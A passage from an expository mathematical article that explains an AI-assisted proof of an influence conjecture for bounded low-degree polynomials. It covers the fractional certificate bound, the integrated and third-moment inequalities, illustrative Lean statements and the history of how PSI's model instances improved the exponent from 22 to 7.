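for every allowed $a$. Let $j$ be a bit with the largest $\sigma_j$, and put the whole budget $K$ on it. Then $K\sigma_j < \sum_S\kappa_St_S$. Dividing all the $\kappa_S$ by $\sigma_j$ gives a packing with a value above $K$, which contradicts the assumption.

The division requires $\sigma_j > 0$. If $\sigma_j = 0$, only the empty set can have positive weight. Flipping the empty set leaves the input unchanged, so both sides of the strict inequality are 0, which is impossible. A formal proof has to treat this case separately because Lean evaluates division by zero as 0, so the packing would have value 0 and give no contradiction.

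With $K = \pi^2d^2$, the bound on packings now yields the certificate.

### Earlier bounds and the best constant

Agarwal and Ben-David (2024) had already proved the certificate bound, with a better constant, in *Oracle Separations for the Quantum-Classical Polynomial Hierarchy*, which studies how a hierarchy of quantum complexity classes behaves relative to a random oracle. Their upper bound is $\pi^2d^2/4$ for polynomials with values in $[0,1]$. Rescaling to $[-1,1]$ doubles every change in value, so the bound becomes $\pi^2d^2/2$, half of Turturean's.

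Agarwal and Ben-David's proof uses the same Chebyshev polynomials as Turturean's and adapts a method that Anshu, Ben-David and Kundu applied to Boolean functions. It replaces each bit with $N$ new ones so that overlapping blocks become disjoint, whereas Turturean introduces one new sign per block. Agarwal and Ben-David get a better constant because in the last step they cite the bound of $2d^2$ by Filmus and colleagues, which is stronger than Turturean's sensitivity lemma by a factor of 2.

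Lovett and Zhang proved the first bound for certificates of this kind, but it depended on $n$. Their certificates had to put enough weight only on sets of bits that change $f$ by at least a chosen $\varepsilon$ when flipped, and the total weight was $O(d^8\log^{16}n/\varepsilon^4)$. To handle overlaps, they drew blocks at random from a packing and deleted the bits that two or more of them shared. They then had to show that flipping the remaining bits still changes the function enough. The factor $\log n$ did not rule out their plan for proving the conjecture, because any bounded polynomial of low degree can be approximated by a function on far fewer bits, for which $\log n$ is of order $d + \log(1/\varepsilon)$. Blanc and colleagues note that the bound of Agarwal and Ben-David reduces the total weight of such certificates to $O(d^2/\varepsilon)$.

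The power $d^2$ is the best possible. For $f(x) = T_d((x_1+\dots+x_n)/n)$, the single-bit changes at the all-ones input add up to almost $2d^2$ when $n$ is large. For $d = 2$ the sum is $8 - 8/n$. So the best constant lies between 2 and $\pi^2/2 \approx 4.93$, and Turturean leaves its exact value open.

### Why a formalization needs the proof

In a pen-and-paper proof, a citation is enough for this step. Blanc and colleagues cite the bound as a known fact, and Huffstutler and colleagues introduce the degree using a related theorem of Anshu, Ben-David and Kundu. Turturean proves the bound to make his paper self-contained, and tells readers who accept the results that they may skip the section.

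A formalizer who can't import the bound from a Lean library has to prove it or assume it. The bound could look as follows, with `flipSet` as in the bijection theorem. This is also an illustration, not PSI's code.

```lean
theorem exists_certificate {n d : ℕ} (f : (Fin n → Bool) → ℝ)
    (hbdd : ∀ x, |f x| ≤ 1)
    (hdeg : ∀ T : Finset (Fin n), d < T.card →
      ∑ x, f x * ∏ i ∈ T, (if x i then (-1 : ℝ) else 1) = 0)
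    (x : Fin n → Bool) :
    ∃ a : Fin n → ℝ, (∀ i, 0 ≤ a i) ∧
      (∀ S, |f x - f (flipSet x S)| ≤ ∑ i ∈ S, a i) ∧
      ∑ i, a i ≤ Real.pi ^ 2 * d ^ 2
```

The hypothesis `hdeg` states that the Fourier coefficient of every set with more than $d$ elements is 0. If `axiom` replaced `theorem`, Lean would accept these lines without a proof, and the formalization would show only that the certificate bound implies the conjecture. It would leave out an essential part of the argument, since no other step connects low degree with small certificates.

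Proving the version with the better constant would also require formalizing the inequality of Filmus and colleagues, which depends on further results from approximation theory. Turturean's version needs only the endpoint case of Markov's inequality. It also spells out details that a citation would leave out. For instance, Agarwal and Ben-David write partway through their proof that it suffices to reach $\pi^2d^2$, although their theorem has $\pi^2d^2/4$. Their calculation then reaches the right constant, so a human reader can ignore the discrepancy, but a formal proof would have to state the correct target.

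The weaker constant makes the main theorem's lower bound on the influence smaller by the factor of 4 mentioned earlier, because that bound is proportional to $1/K^2$, where $K$ is the cost of the certificates. Replacing $4d^2$ by $2d^2$ in Corollary 6.10 would gain a further factor of 2 without changing the powers of the variance and the degree.

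## From Boolean functions to an influential variable

A bounded polynomial of low degree has a low-cost certificate at every input, and a Boolean function with low-cost certificates has an influential bit. Sections 7 and 8 of Turturean's paper combine these two facts. Almost all of the argument holds for any real function $f$ on $\{-1,1\}^n$ that has a certificate of cost at most $K$ at every input. The degree is used only in the last step, to set $K$.

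### Cutting the function at a level

For a real number $t$, the threshold function $g_t$ is 1 at the inputs with $f(x) > t$ and 0 at all others. Let $a$ be a certificate of $f$ at an input $x$ with $f(x) \ne t$. Dividing every weight by $|f(x)-t|$ turns $a$ into a certificate of $g_t$. To see this, suppose that flipping a set $S$ of bits changes the value of $g_t$. Then $t$ lies between $f(x)$ and $f(x^S)$, possibly at $f(x^S)$ itself, so

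$$a(S) \ge |f(x)-f(x^S)| \ge |f(x)-t|,$$

and after the division the weights of the bits in $S$ add up to at least 1.

In PSI's four-bit example, $f(x) = 0.1 + 0.5x_4 + 0.2x_1x_2 + 0.1x_3$ has the value 0.9 when all bits are 1. The weights 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5 form a certificate at this input, with cost 1. For the level $t = 0.5$, we divide the weights by $0.9 - 0.5 = 0.4$, which raises the cost to 2.5. For $t = 0.89$, we divide by $0.9 - 0.89 = 0.01$, which raises it to 100, although putting weight 1 on each of the four bits would also give a certificate, with cost 4.

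In Lean, the lemma could look as follows, with `flipSet` as before. PSI's own version may differ.

```lean
theorem threshold_certificate {n : ℕ} (f : (Fin n → Bool) → ℝ)
    (x : Fin n → Bool) (a : Fin n → ℝ) (t : ℝ) (hx : f x ≠ t)
    (ha : ∀ S, |f x - f (flipSet x S)| ≤ ∑ i ∈ S, a i)
    (S : Finset (Fin n))
    (hS : ¬ (t < f x ↔ t < f (flipSet x S))) :
    1 ≤ ∑ i ∈ S, a i / |f x - t|
```

The hypothesis `hS` means that flipping $S$ changes the value of $g_t$. `hx` excludes inputs with $f(x) = t$, where the conclusion would become $1 \le 0$ because Lean defines division by zero as 0.

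Turturean puts a weight of 1 on every bit at the inputs with $f(x) = t$, but any other certificate of $g_t$ would also work there. These inputs are 0-inputs of $g_t$, and each pair that contains one adds a positive term to the smaller side of the inequality. Dropping those terms leaves a true inequality that does not involve the weights chosen at these inputs.

Blanc and colleagues draw $t$ at random from an interval instead. Since $f$ has only finitely many values, $t$ equals one of them with probability 0, and they can ignore that case. A formal version of their argument would have to include a proof that these levels have measure zero and restrict its claims to the other levels. Turturean's inequality holds at every level.

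### Integrating over all levels

Fix positive weights $w_j$ as in the all-pairs inequality, and choose a certificate $a^x$ of $f$ at every input $x$. The weighted overlap of two certificates is

$$s_{xy} = \sum_{j:\,x_j\ne y_j} w_j\,a^x_j\,a^y_j.$$

For a pair with $f(y) < t < f(x)$, the two divisions turn this overlap into $s_{xy}$ divided by $(f(x)-t)(t-f(y))$. The all-pairs inequality for $g_t$ therefore gives

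$$\sum_{x,y}\frac{(t-f(y))\,(f(x)-t)}{s_{xy}} \le 2^{n-1}\sum_j\frac{b_j(g_t)}{w_j},$$

where the left-hand sum runs over all such pairs and $b_j(g_t)$ is the number of 1-inputs of $g_t$ that become 0-inputs when bit $j$ flips. On the left, the level now appears only in the numerators and in the choice of pairs, so we can integrate over $t$ one pair at a time. Write $\Delta$ for the gap $f(x)-f(y)$ and $u$ for $t-f(y)$. Apart from the factor $1/s_{xy}$, the pair then contributes

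$$\int_0^\Delta u(\Delta-u)\,du = \Big[\tfrac12\Delta u^2-\tfrac13u^3\Big]_0^\Delta = \tfrac16\Delta^3.$$

On the right, an input $x$ counts towards $b_j(g_t)$ when $f(x^j) \le t < f(x)$. The levels for which this happens form an interval of length $f(x)-f(x^j)$, or no interval at all if $f(x) \le f(x^j)$. So each pair of neighbours $x$ and $x^j$ contributes $|f(x)-f(x^j)|$ exactly once. The integral of $b_j(g_t)$ is $2^{n-1}L_j(f)$, where

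$$L_j(f) = \mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x^j)|$$

is the mean absolute increment of bit $j$. The result is the integrated all-pairs inequality:

$$\frac16\sum_{f(x)>f(y)}\frac{(f(x)-f(y))^3}{s_{xy}} \le 4^{n-1}\sum_j\frac{L_j(f)}{w_j}.$$

At a single level $t$, a bit that changes $f$ by only 0.001 can still change $g_t$ from 0 to 1 if many values of $f$ lie close to $t$. Integrating over $t$ removes this difficulty because each change in $f$ counts in proportion to its size. Blanc and colleagues use one random level, so they need a separate estimate of how often $f$ takes values just above it. Huffstutler and colleagues also convert the polynomial to a Boolean function, but theirs is defined only at some inputs. They get back to the polynomial with a covariance inequality that follows from the older theorem on decision trees.

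The function $f(x) = x_1$ shows how loose the integrated inequality can be. Its minimum-weight certificate puts weight 2 on the first bit, and the two sides of the inequality are $4^{n-1}/(3w_1)$ and $2\cdot4^{n-1}/w_1$, which differ by a factor of 6. The all-pairs inequality would be exact for this function if the certificates of $g_t$ had weight 1. But the divided certificates have weight $2/(1-t)$ at the 1-inputs and $2/(1+t)$ at the 0-inputs, and at least one of these is 2 or more at every level.

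Mathlib defines the integral of a non-integrable function as 0, just as it defines division by zero as 0, so a formal proof has to establish integrability before it compares two integrals. Integrability is easy to prove here because both sides are finite sums of functions that are polynomial on a bounded interval and 0 outside it. On the left-hand side, Turturean replaces each factor $f(x)-t$ or $t-f(y)$ by 0 where it is negative. Pairs that don't straddle $t$ then contribute nothing, so the sum can run over the same pairs at every level.

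### The third-moment inequality

Let $M$ be the largest of the mean absolute increments. Choose a number $r$, and let $A$ be the set of inputs with $f(x) > r$ and $B$ the set of inputs with $f(y) \le r$. In the integrated inequality, keep only the pairs with $x$ in $A$ and $y$ in $B$. For these, $f(x)-f(y)$ is at least $f(x)-r$, so

$$\sum_{(x,y)\in A\times B}\frac{(f(x)-r)^3}{s_{xy}} \le 6\cdot4^{n-1}M\sum_j\frac1{w_j}.$$

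This has the same form as the all-pairs inequality, with the vectors $a^x/(f(x)-r)^3$ in place of the certificates at the 1-inputs. The lemma that removed the weights in the Boolean case therefore applies again:

$$\Big(\sum_{x\in A}\frac{(f(x)-r)^3}{\|a^x\|_1}\Big)\Big(\sum_{y\in B}\frac1{\|a^y\|_1}\Big) \le 6\cdot4^{n-1}M.$$

The entries of $a^x/(f(x)-r)^3$ can be enormous when $f(x)$ is close to $r$. They do no harm, because the lemma's conclusion contains only the reciprocals of the total weights. Since every certificate of $f$ costs at most $K$, we can replace both costs by $K$. Dividing by $4^n$ then gives the third-moment inequality,

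$$\mathbb{E}\big[((f-r)^+)^3\big]\cdot\Pr[f\le r] \le \tfrac32K^2M,$$

where $(f-r)^+$ is $f-r$ when this is positive and 0 otherwise. Every certificate of $f$ is also a certificate of $-f$, and the two functions have the same increments. So the inequality also holds with $(r-f)^+$ and $\Pr[f\ge r]$ on the left.

Both versions are weak if the probability on the left is small. Turturean therefore takes $r$ to be a median $m$, for which both probabilities are at least $\frac12$. Each of the two averages is then at most $3K^2M$, and together they give

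$$\mathbb{E}\,|f-m|^3 \le 6K^2M.$$

To get back to the variance, note that the average of $(f-c)^2$ is smallest when $c$ is the mean, so $\mathrm{Var}(f) \le \mathbb{E}[(f-m)^2]$. Two uses of the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality show that $(\mathbb{E}[z^2])^3 \le (\mathbb{E}|z|^3)^2$ for every function $z$. With $z = f-m$ we obtain $\mathrm{Var}(f)^{3/2} \le 6K^2M$, which is Theorem 1.3: if $f$ isn't constant, some bit $j$ satisfies

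$$\mathbb{E}\,|f(x)-f(x^j)| \ge \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)^{3/2}}{6K^2}.$$

The theorem assumes no bound on the values of $f$, so its exponents must make both sides scale equally when $f$ is multiplied by a constant $c > 0$. This multiplies the increments by $c$, the variance by $c^2$ and the certificate costs by $c$, so both sides grow by the factor $c$.

The four-bit polynomial satisfies the hypothesis with $K = 1$. No smaller $K$ works, because at the all-ones input the four single flips change the value by 0.2, 0.2, 0.1 and 0.5, which add up to 1. The theorem guarantees that some bit has a mean absolute increment of at least about 0.0033, and bit 4 has 0.5.

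A formal proof needs an explicit median, so Turturean takes the smallest value $m$ of $f$ for which at least half the inputs satisfy $f(x) \le m$. Fewer than half the inputs then satisfy $f(x) < m$, so at least half satisfy $f(x) \ge m$. He also states the theorem without roots or division, as $\mathrm{Var}(f)^3 \le 36K^4L_j(f)^2$.

### From increments to influences

The conjecture is about average squared changes. The quickest way to bound them from below is the inequality $L_j(f)^2 \le 4\,\mathrm{Inf}_j(f)$, which holds because the square of an average is at most the average of the squares. With $K = \pi^2d^2$, it gives a bit whose influence is at least $\mathrm{Var}(f)^3/(144\pi^8d^8)$. This proves the conjecture, but with worse exponents than the main theorem.

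Squaring the mean absolute increment gives a weak lower bound on a bit's influence when flipping the bit rarely changes $f$ but does so by a large amount. Suppose flipping a bit changes $f$ by 1 on a fraction $q$ of the inputs and not at all on the rest. Its mean absolute increment is $q$ and its influence is $q/4$ (influences carry the factor $\frac14$ in this part of the paper), but squaring gives only $q^2/4$. Turturean avoids this loss by first removing the bits whose changes are typically small.

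Write $V$ for the variance of $f$ and $L$ for the sum of all the $L_k(f)$. Call a bit $k$ light if

$$\mathrm{Inf}_k(f) < \frac{2V}{5L}\,L_k(f).$$

Since the $L_k(f)$ add up to $L$, the influences of the light bits add up to at most $\frac25V$. Now let $h(x)$ be the average of $f$ over all settings of the light bits, with the other bits fixed as in $x$. We can form $h$ by averaging over one bit at a time. For a single bit $j$ this means replacing $f(x)$ by $(f(x)+f(x^j))/2$, which has four effects:

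- The variance falls by exactly $\mathrm{Inf}_j(f)$.
- No bit's influence or mean absolute increment grows.
- The mean absolute increment of bit $j$ becomes 0.
- The vector $(a^x+a^{x^j})/2$ is a certificate of the new function at $x$, so the costs remain at most $K$.

By induction over the light bits, $h$ has variance at least $\frac35V$ and certificates of cost at most $K$. Theorem 1.3 applies to $h$ and gives a bit $j$ with

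$$L_j(h) \ge \frac{(3V/5)^{3/2}}{6K^2} > 0.$$

This bit can't be light, because averaging has reduced the increments of all light bits to 0. Its influence on the original function is therefore at least $\frac{2V}{5L}L_j(f)$. Since $L_j(f) \ge L_j(h)$, we get

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j(f) \ge \frac{2V}{5L}\cdot\frac{(3V/5)^{3/2}}{6K^2} = \frac{\sqrt{15}}{125}\cdot\frac{V^{5/2}}{L\,K^2}.$$

This is Theorem 1.4. The fractions $\frac25$ and $\frac35$ are the best choice for this argument. If the light bits could take up a fraction $\theta$ of the variance, the constant would be $\theta(1-\theta)^{3/2}/6$, which is largest at $\theta = \frac25$.

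In the four-bit example, the mean absolute increments are 0.1, 0.1, 0.1 and 0.5, so $L = 0.8$. A bit is light if its influence is less than 0.03625 times its mean absolute increment. The ratio of influence to mean absolute increment is 0.05 for bits 1 and 2, 0.025 for bit 3 and 0.125 for bit 4, so only bit 3 is light. Averaging over bit 3 replaces the term $0.1x_3$ with the constant 0.05 and lowers the variance from 0.0725 to 0.07. Bit 1 has the same mean absolute increment as bit 3 but twice the influence, because flipping it changes the value by 0.2 on half the inputs, while flipping bit 3 always changes it by 0.1.

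The main theorem now follows by substitution. For a function of degree at most $d$ with values in $[-1,1]$, the certificate bound gives $K = \pi^2d^2$, and Corollary 6.10 gives $L \le 4d^2$. Hence

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j(f) \ge \frac{\sqrt{15}}{125}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)^{5/2}}{4d^2\cdot\pi^4d^4} = \frac{\sqrt{15}}{500\,\pi^4}\cdot\frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)^{5/2}}{d^6}.$$

Four of the six powers of $d$ come from $K^2$ and two from $L$. Using $L \le K$ instead of the separate bound on $L$ would give the same exponents with a constant about 2.5 times smaller.

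For a particular polynomial, the two general bounds can be far larger than the true values. On the scale of $[-1,1]$, the four-bit polynomial has certificates of cost 2, compared with the general bound of $4\pi^2 \approx 39.5$, and its increments add up to 1.6, compared with the bound of 16. With the true values, Theorem 1.4 guarantees an influence of about $2.2\cdot10^{-4}$. This is about 3,900 times what the main theorem guarantees from the degree alone, but still far below the actual influence of 0.25.

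### The plan of Lovett and Zhang

Lovett and Zhang had already planned to prove the conjecture by cutting $f$ at certain levels and using fractional certificates. Their plan relies on a conjectured variant of Michel Talagrand's inequality. The original inequality implies that if $X$ and $Y$ are large sets of bit strings, most points of $X$ are close in Euclidean distance to the convex hull of $Y$, the set of all weighted averages of members of $Y$. Lovett and Zhang instead used $L_\infty$ distance, the largest difference in any one coordinate, and conjectured that $X$ and $Y$ are still close if neither set has an influential variable.

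Low-weight certificates separate the two sets. Suppose that $x$ has a certificate of total weight $k$, and that every $y$ in $Y$ differs from $x$ on bits of total weight at least 1. If we pick a bit at random in proportion to the weights, $x$ and $y$ differ on it with probability at least $1/k$. The same bound holds for averages of members of $Y$, so every point of the convex hull of $Y$ differs from $x$ by at least $1/k$ in some coordinate. If $X$ and $Y$ are the sets of inputs where $f$ is well below and well above its mean, their conjecture would then give a variable that is influential for one of the two sets. To transfer this influence to $f$, they choose the cut so that few values of $f$ lie just above the lower level.

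Turturean's counterexample is the earlier function with 1,024 groups of 10 bits, called the tribes function because its groups are known as tribes. With the bits written as 0s and 1s, let $X$ be the set of 1-inputs and $Y$ the set of 0-inputs. Any 1-input $x$ has a tribe that is all ones, and every 0-input has at least one 0 in that tribe. Every average of 0-inputs therefore differs from $x$ by at least $1/10$ in some coordinate. Changing the first bit of every all-ones tribe of $x$ to 0 gives a 0-input, and doing the same with each of the other nine positions gives nine more. The largest coordinate difference between $x$ and the average of these ten 0-inputs is exactly $1/10$.

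The conjecture requires some variable to be influential for $X$ or $Y$, but flipping any given bit takes a random member of either set out of that set with probability at most $1/1023$. With $2^{20}$ tribes of 20 bits each, this probability drops below one in a million, while the distance falls only to $1/20$.

With the roles of the sets exchanged, the example does not violate the inequality, because a 0-input is only $1/1024$ away from the convex hull of the 1-inputs. This asymmetry explains why the two-sided inequality needs both of its averages. Blanc and colleagues show that, for a Boolean function, the distance from an input to the convex hull of the inputs with the other value is the reciprocal of the smallest certificate cost. By the two-sided inequality, some influence is therefore at least four times the product of two average distances, one for each value of the function. For the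 tribes function with 1,024 tribes, this lower bound is about 0.00009, which is below the true influence of about 0.0007, whereas the one-sided version required 0.09. Exchanging the values 0 and 1 gives a function for which the other average is needed.

Lovett and Zhang wanted to apply their inequality to sets that come from low-degree polynomials. The tribes function doesn't rule out the inequality for such sets, because its degree is 10,240, the same as its number of bits. The third-moment inequality now provides a substitute for sets separated by a gap in the values of $f$. If $f \ge r+\theta$ on a fraction $\alpha$ of inputs and $f \le r$ on a fraction $\beta$, some bit has a mean absolute increment of at least $2\theta^3\alpha\beta/(3K^2)$.

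### How sharp the exponents are

The average of $n$ signs, $f(x) = (x_1+\dots+x_n)/n$, has variance $1/n$ and certificates of cost 2. Its increments add up to 2. The guarantees of Theorems 1.3 and 1.4 are both too small by a factor of order $\sqrt n$:

| | Guaranteed for some bit | True for every bit |
|---|---|---|
| Mean absolute increment | $n^{-3/2}/24$ | $2/n$ |
| Influence | $(\sqrt{15}/1000)\,n^{-5/2}$ | $1/n^2$ |

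For $n = 10{,}000$, the true influence is $10^{-8}$, and the theorem guarantees about $3.9\cdot10^{-13}$, which is smaller by a factor of roughly 26,000. The $\sqrt n$ accounts for a factor of 100, and the constants account for the rest.

The smallest possible certificate cost here is 2, so better certificates would not help. This function has no light bits, so averaging over them does not explain the missing factor either. The factor is already missing in the Boolean inequality. For the majority function on a large odd number $n$ of bits, the lowest-cost certificates make the left-hand side of the two-sided inequality about $0.64/n$, whereas every bit has influence about $0.8/\sqrt n$.

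The same average limits what any theorem of this type can achieve. Suppose that, for some constant $c > 0$, every bounded function $f$ of degree $d$ has a bit whose influence is at least $c\,\mathrm{Var}(f)^\alpha/d^\beta$. Then $\alpha$ must be at least 2, because the average of $n$ signs has degree 1 and each of its influences equals the square of its variance. In degree 1, some bit always has influence at least $\mathrm{Var}(f)^2$. The absolute values of the variables' coefficients add up to at most 1, so the variance, which is the sum of the squared coefficients, is at most the largest absolute value. The square of that value is the influence of the corresponding bit.

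The tribes function on $n$ bits has influences of order $(\log n)/n$, variance above a fixed positive constant, and degree at most $n$, so $\beta$ must be at least 1. The main theorem has $\alpha = \frac52$ and $\beta = 6$.

Turturean writes that it is not known what the best exponents are or whether $\alpha = 2$ is possible. He asks whether certificates of cost at most $K$ always imply an influence of at least a constant times $\mathrm{Var}(f)^2/K^2$. The two-sided inequality proves this for Boolean functions. A proof for real-valued functions would improve the main theorem to $\alpha = 2$ and $\beta = 4$.

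## The three versions checked during the run

PSI's research system first produced a complete proof of the conjecture with exponent 22, then revised it twice, lowering the exponent to 11 and then to 7, the value in Corollary 1.2. Lean accepted all three versions. Turturean records this in an appendix on the timeline of the discovery, and a disclosure at the front of the paper describes what people and AI models each contributed.

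### People and models

According to the disclosure, AI models produced the mathematical statements in the paper. Turturean scoped the problem, developed the research system and ran it on PSI's infrastructure. He calls the system a harness, the usual word for software that gives a language model tasks and tools and passes on its output.

The harness ran separate copies, or instances, of a non-public Anthropic model. They searched for existing ideas, proposed new ones, and combined and tested them. Some also supervised other instances' work and communication. After the run, Turturean prompted an instance of a non-public Anthropic model to write a first draft of the paper. He reviewed and edited the draft and takes responsibility for its correctness.

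Accounts of the discovery assign credit differently. PSI's announcement credits the research system, while Blanc and colleagues write that Turturean discovered the proof using the system and the model. Aaronson names Turturean and Jim Halverson as the leaders of the effort and also congratulates Claude, Anthropic's model.

### The order of discovery

The instances began with older results. From the literature they brought in Reimer's inequality, the Butterfly Lemma behind it, and the dual inequality of Kahn, Saks and Smyth. They then set themselves the goal of finding a version of these results for fractional certificates. The main statements of the paper followed in this order:

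| | Order proposed | Order proved |
|---|---|---|
| Two-sided inequality | 1 | 3 |
| Integration over all levels | 2 | 6 |
| Antipodal inequality | 3 | 1 |
| All-pairs inequality | 4 | 3 |
| Determinant inequality | 5 | 1 |
| Bijection theorem | 6 | 3 |
| Averaging over coordinates | 7 | 7 |

Turturean worked out the order of the proofs afterward, as best he could. Proofs that the instances wrote down together share a number, so no number is missing.

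The instances proposed the results about Boolean functions in largely the reverse of their order in the finished proof. They started with the two-sided inequality, the last result in that chain, before they had anything to prove it with. They then proposed the antipodal inequality, which is only about pairs of opposite inputs, and proved it before the two-sided inequality. The last Boolean statement they proposed was the bijection theorem, where the finished proof begins.

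In the finished paper, the determinant inequality is a corollary of the bijection theorem, but in the table it was proved before the theorem. It must have first been proved another way, unless the retrospective dating is wrong. Perhaps the instances worked with the determinant directly and only later noticed that it yields a permutation.

On the third day of the run, the model proved the bijection theorem, the all-pairs inequality and the two-sided inequality, and produced the first complete proof of the conjecture. It wrote that proof in ordinary mathematics first, and Lean checked a formal version afterwards. Turturean doesn't say whether the instances also used Lean while searching for the proof.

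### From a bound to an exponent

On the scale of $[-1,1]$, the first complete proof gave a variable with

$$\mathrm{Inf}_j(f) \ge \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)^8}{2^{23}\,\pi^{12}\,d^{12}}.$$

On the scale of the original conjecture, a polynomial $p$ with values in $[0,1]$ has variance $v = \mathrm{Var}(f)/4$, and the bound becomes $v^8/(128\,\pi^{12}d^{12})$.

All three versions have the form $A\,v^a/d^b$ with a constant $A$. We want the smallest whole number $k$ for which this is always at least $(v/d)^k$. If $k$ were smaller than $b$, the inequality would fail for large $d$. For $k \ge b$, the hardest case is the largest variance and the smallest degree, $v = \frac14$ and $d = 1$, because here $b$ is larger than $a$. The condition is then

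$$4^{\,k-a} \ge \frac1A.$$

For the first version, $1/A = 128\,\pi^{12}$ is about 118 million, which lies between $4^{13}$ (about 67 million) and $4^{14}$ (about 268 million). So $k - 8$ has to be 14, and the exponent is 22.

The power of $d$ in this bound is only 12, and the other 10 in the exponent 22 absorbs the constant. For polynomials with fixed variance and large degree, the exponent 22 therefore makes the first version look much weaker than it is.

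### Choosing a single level

Turturean doesn't describe the proof of this bound, but the exposition by Blanc and colleagues proves a bound with the same powers, $\Omega(v^8/d^{12})$. Their proof applies the two-sided inequality at a single level $t$, while the final version integrates over all levels.

Suppose $p$ has a fractional certificate of cost at most $K$ at every input. With the weights divided by $|p(x)-t|$, the two-sided inequality for the threshold function $g_t$ guarantees that some bit has an influence on $g_t$ of at least

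$$\frac{4}{K^2}\,\mathbb{E}\big[(p-t)^+\big]\,\mathbb{E}\big[(t-p)^+\big].$$

Let $\mu$ be the mean of $p$ and let $\sigma = \mathbb{E}|p-\mu|$ be its average distance from the mean. Both averages equal $\sigma/2$ at $t = \mu$, because the deviations above and below the mean balance. Moving $t$ changes each average by at most the distance moved, so both are at least $\sigma/4$ whenever $t$ is within $\sigma/4$ of the mean. For each such $t$, some bit has influence at least $\sigma^2/(4K^2)$ on $g_t$.

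To get from $g_t$ back to $p$, Blanc and colleagues choose a small width $\theta$ and separate two cases. If flipping bit $i$ takes $p$ from above $t$ to $t$ or below, then either $p(x)$ lies in the window between $t$ and $t+\theta$, or $p$ drops by more than $\theta$. Markov's inequality, applied to the squared change, limits how often a large drop can happen. The result is

$$I_i(g_t) \le 2\Pr[t < p \le t+\theta] + \frac{\mathrm{Inf}_i[p]}{\theta^2}.$$

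At an unlucky level, many values of $p$ may crowd into the window. Blanc and colleagues therefore draw $t$ at random from the interval of length $\sigma/2$ around the mean. Any given value of $p$ falls into the window for a stretch of levels no longer than $\theta$, so on average the window contains $p(x)$ with probability at most $2\theta/\sigma$. Writing $M$ for the largest influence on $p$, we get

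$$\frac{\sigma^2}{4K^2} \le \frac{4\theta}{\sigma} + \frac{M}{\theta^2}.$$

A narrow window keeps the first term on the right small but inflates the second. With $\theta = \sigma^3/(32K^2)$, the first term is exactly half of the left-hand side. The other half has to come from the influence, so

$$M \ge \theta^2\cdot\frac{\sigma^2}{8K^2} = \frac{\sigma^8}{2^{13}K^6}.$$

Most of the eighth power comes from the window, since $\theta^2$ contributes $\sigma^6/K^4$. For values in $[0,1]$, $\sigma$ is at least $v$, because $|p-\mu|$ is at most 1 and therefore at least its own square. Turturean's certificate bound on this scale is $K = \pi^2d^2/2$. Substituting $v$ for $\sigma$ and this value for $K$ gives exactly the first version's bound, $v^8/(128\,\pi^{12}d^{12})$.

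This calculation is a reconstruction, since Blanc and colleagues don't track constants and choose $\theta = (\sigma M)^{1/3}$. Their choice would give 8,000 in the denominator instead of $2^{13} = 8{,}192$. The exact match makes it likely that the first version used the single-level argument with the window set to take up half of the left-hand side.

PSI's four-bit polynomial shows how much the window weakens the guaranteed influence. It has certificates of cost 1 and $\sigma = 0.25$, so $\theta$ is about 0.0005. For some bit, the argument counts only changes of this size, on about 0.8 percent of the inputs, so it guarantees an influence of $1.9\cdot10^{-9}$. For the same certificates, Theorem 1.4 of the final paper guarantees about $2.2\cdot10^{-4}$.

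### From 22 to 11

After the first proof, PSI had the instances use their intermediate results to work on open problems, which led to the better exponents. Integrating over all levels, which makes the window unnecessary, gave exponent 11. This was the second idea the instances had proposed, before the antipodal inequality, but the first complete proof did not use it.

Turturean gives the exponent of this version but not its bound. A likely candidate is the bound that follows from Theorem 1.3 by squaring the mean absolute increment:

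$$\mathrm{Inf}_j(f) \ge \frac{\mathrm{Var}(f)^3}{144\,\pi^8d^8}.$$

On the scale of $[0,1]$ this is $Av^3/d^8$ with $A = 4/(9\pi^8)$, so $1/A$ is about 21,349. This is between $4^7 = 16{,}384$ and $4^8 = 65{,}536$, so the exponent is $3 + 8 = 11$, as reported.

This too is a reconstruction, and the evidence for it is weaker, because a range of other constants would also give 11. Still, the instances apparently used the weaker certificate bound that Turturean's paper proves in full. With Agarwal and Ben-David's better constant, the same two arguments would have given exponents of 19 and 9 instead of 22 and 11.

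If both reconstructions are right, the change from 22 to 11 also removed the two-sided inequality from the proof of the main theorem. The single-level argument depends on that inequality, whereas the integration starts from the all-pairs inequality. The two-sided inequality was the statement the instances proposed first, and it set the direction of the search.

### From 11 to 7

Averaging over the light coordinates avoids squaring the mean absolute increment and gives the published theorem's bound, with $v^{5/2}/d^6$. Here $1/A$ is about 393, between $4^{3.5} = 128$ and $4^{4.5} = 512$, so the exponent is 7.

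Turturean attributes this step to the averaging "together with" the bound of $4d^2$ on the sum of the mean absolute increments, and this bound is necessary. The certificates already bound the sum by $\pi^2d^2$, but with that weaker estimate, $1/A$ would be about 970 and the exponent would be 8.

The following table compares the three versions for polynomials with values in $[0,1]$. The middle row uses the reconstructed bound.

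| Exponent | Bound on the influence | Guaranteed for the four-bit polynomial |
|---|---|---|
| 22 | $v^8/(128\,\pi^{12}d^{12})$ | $1.6\cdot10^{-21}$ |
| 11 | $4v^3/(9\pi^8d^8)$ | $7.0\cdot10^{-11}$ |
| 7 | $8\sqrt{15}\,v^{5/2}/(125\,\pi^4d^6)$ | $5.6\cdot10^{-8}$ |

The exponent also affects the upper bound on how many queries a classical algorithm needs to simulate a quantum one. For one quantum query, with an error of 0.1 on all but a tenth of the inputs, exponent 22 gives a bound of about $7\cdot10^{80}$ classical queries. Exponent 11 gives $1.7\cdot10^{41}$, and exponent 7 gives $6.6\cdot10^{26}$. All three versions prove the conjecture, which requires only some fixed exponent.

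All three versions can share the certificate bound and everything from the bijection theorem to the all-pairs inequality. Going from 22 to 11 replaces the window argument with integrals of polynomials. Going from 11 to 7 keeps Theorem 1.3 and adds the averaging lemmas and the separate bound on the increments. Lean would have to check the new parts and whatever depends on them, but the shared theorems could stay unchanged. Neither the paper nor the announcement describes how PSI actually handled the revisions.

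The announcement mentions Lean's acceptance only for the first complete proof and the final version. The appendix also lists a check for exponent 11. Turturean's disclosure refers readers to PSI's repository for the formalization of Theorem 1.1 and Corollary 1.2, the exponent-7 version. It does not mention the two earlier versions.

### What PSI has not disclosed

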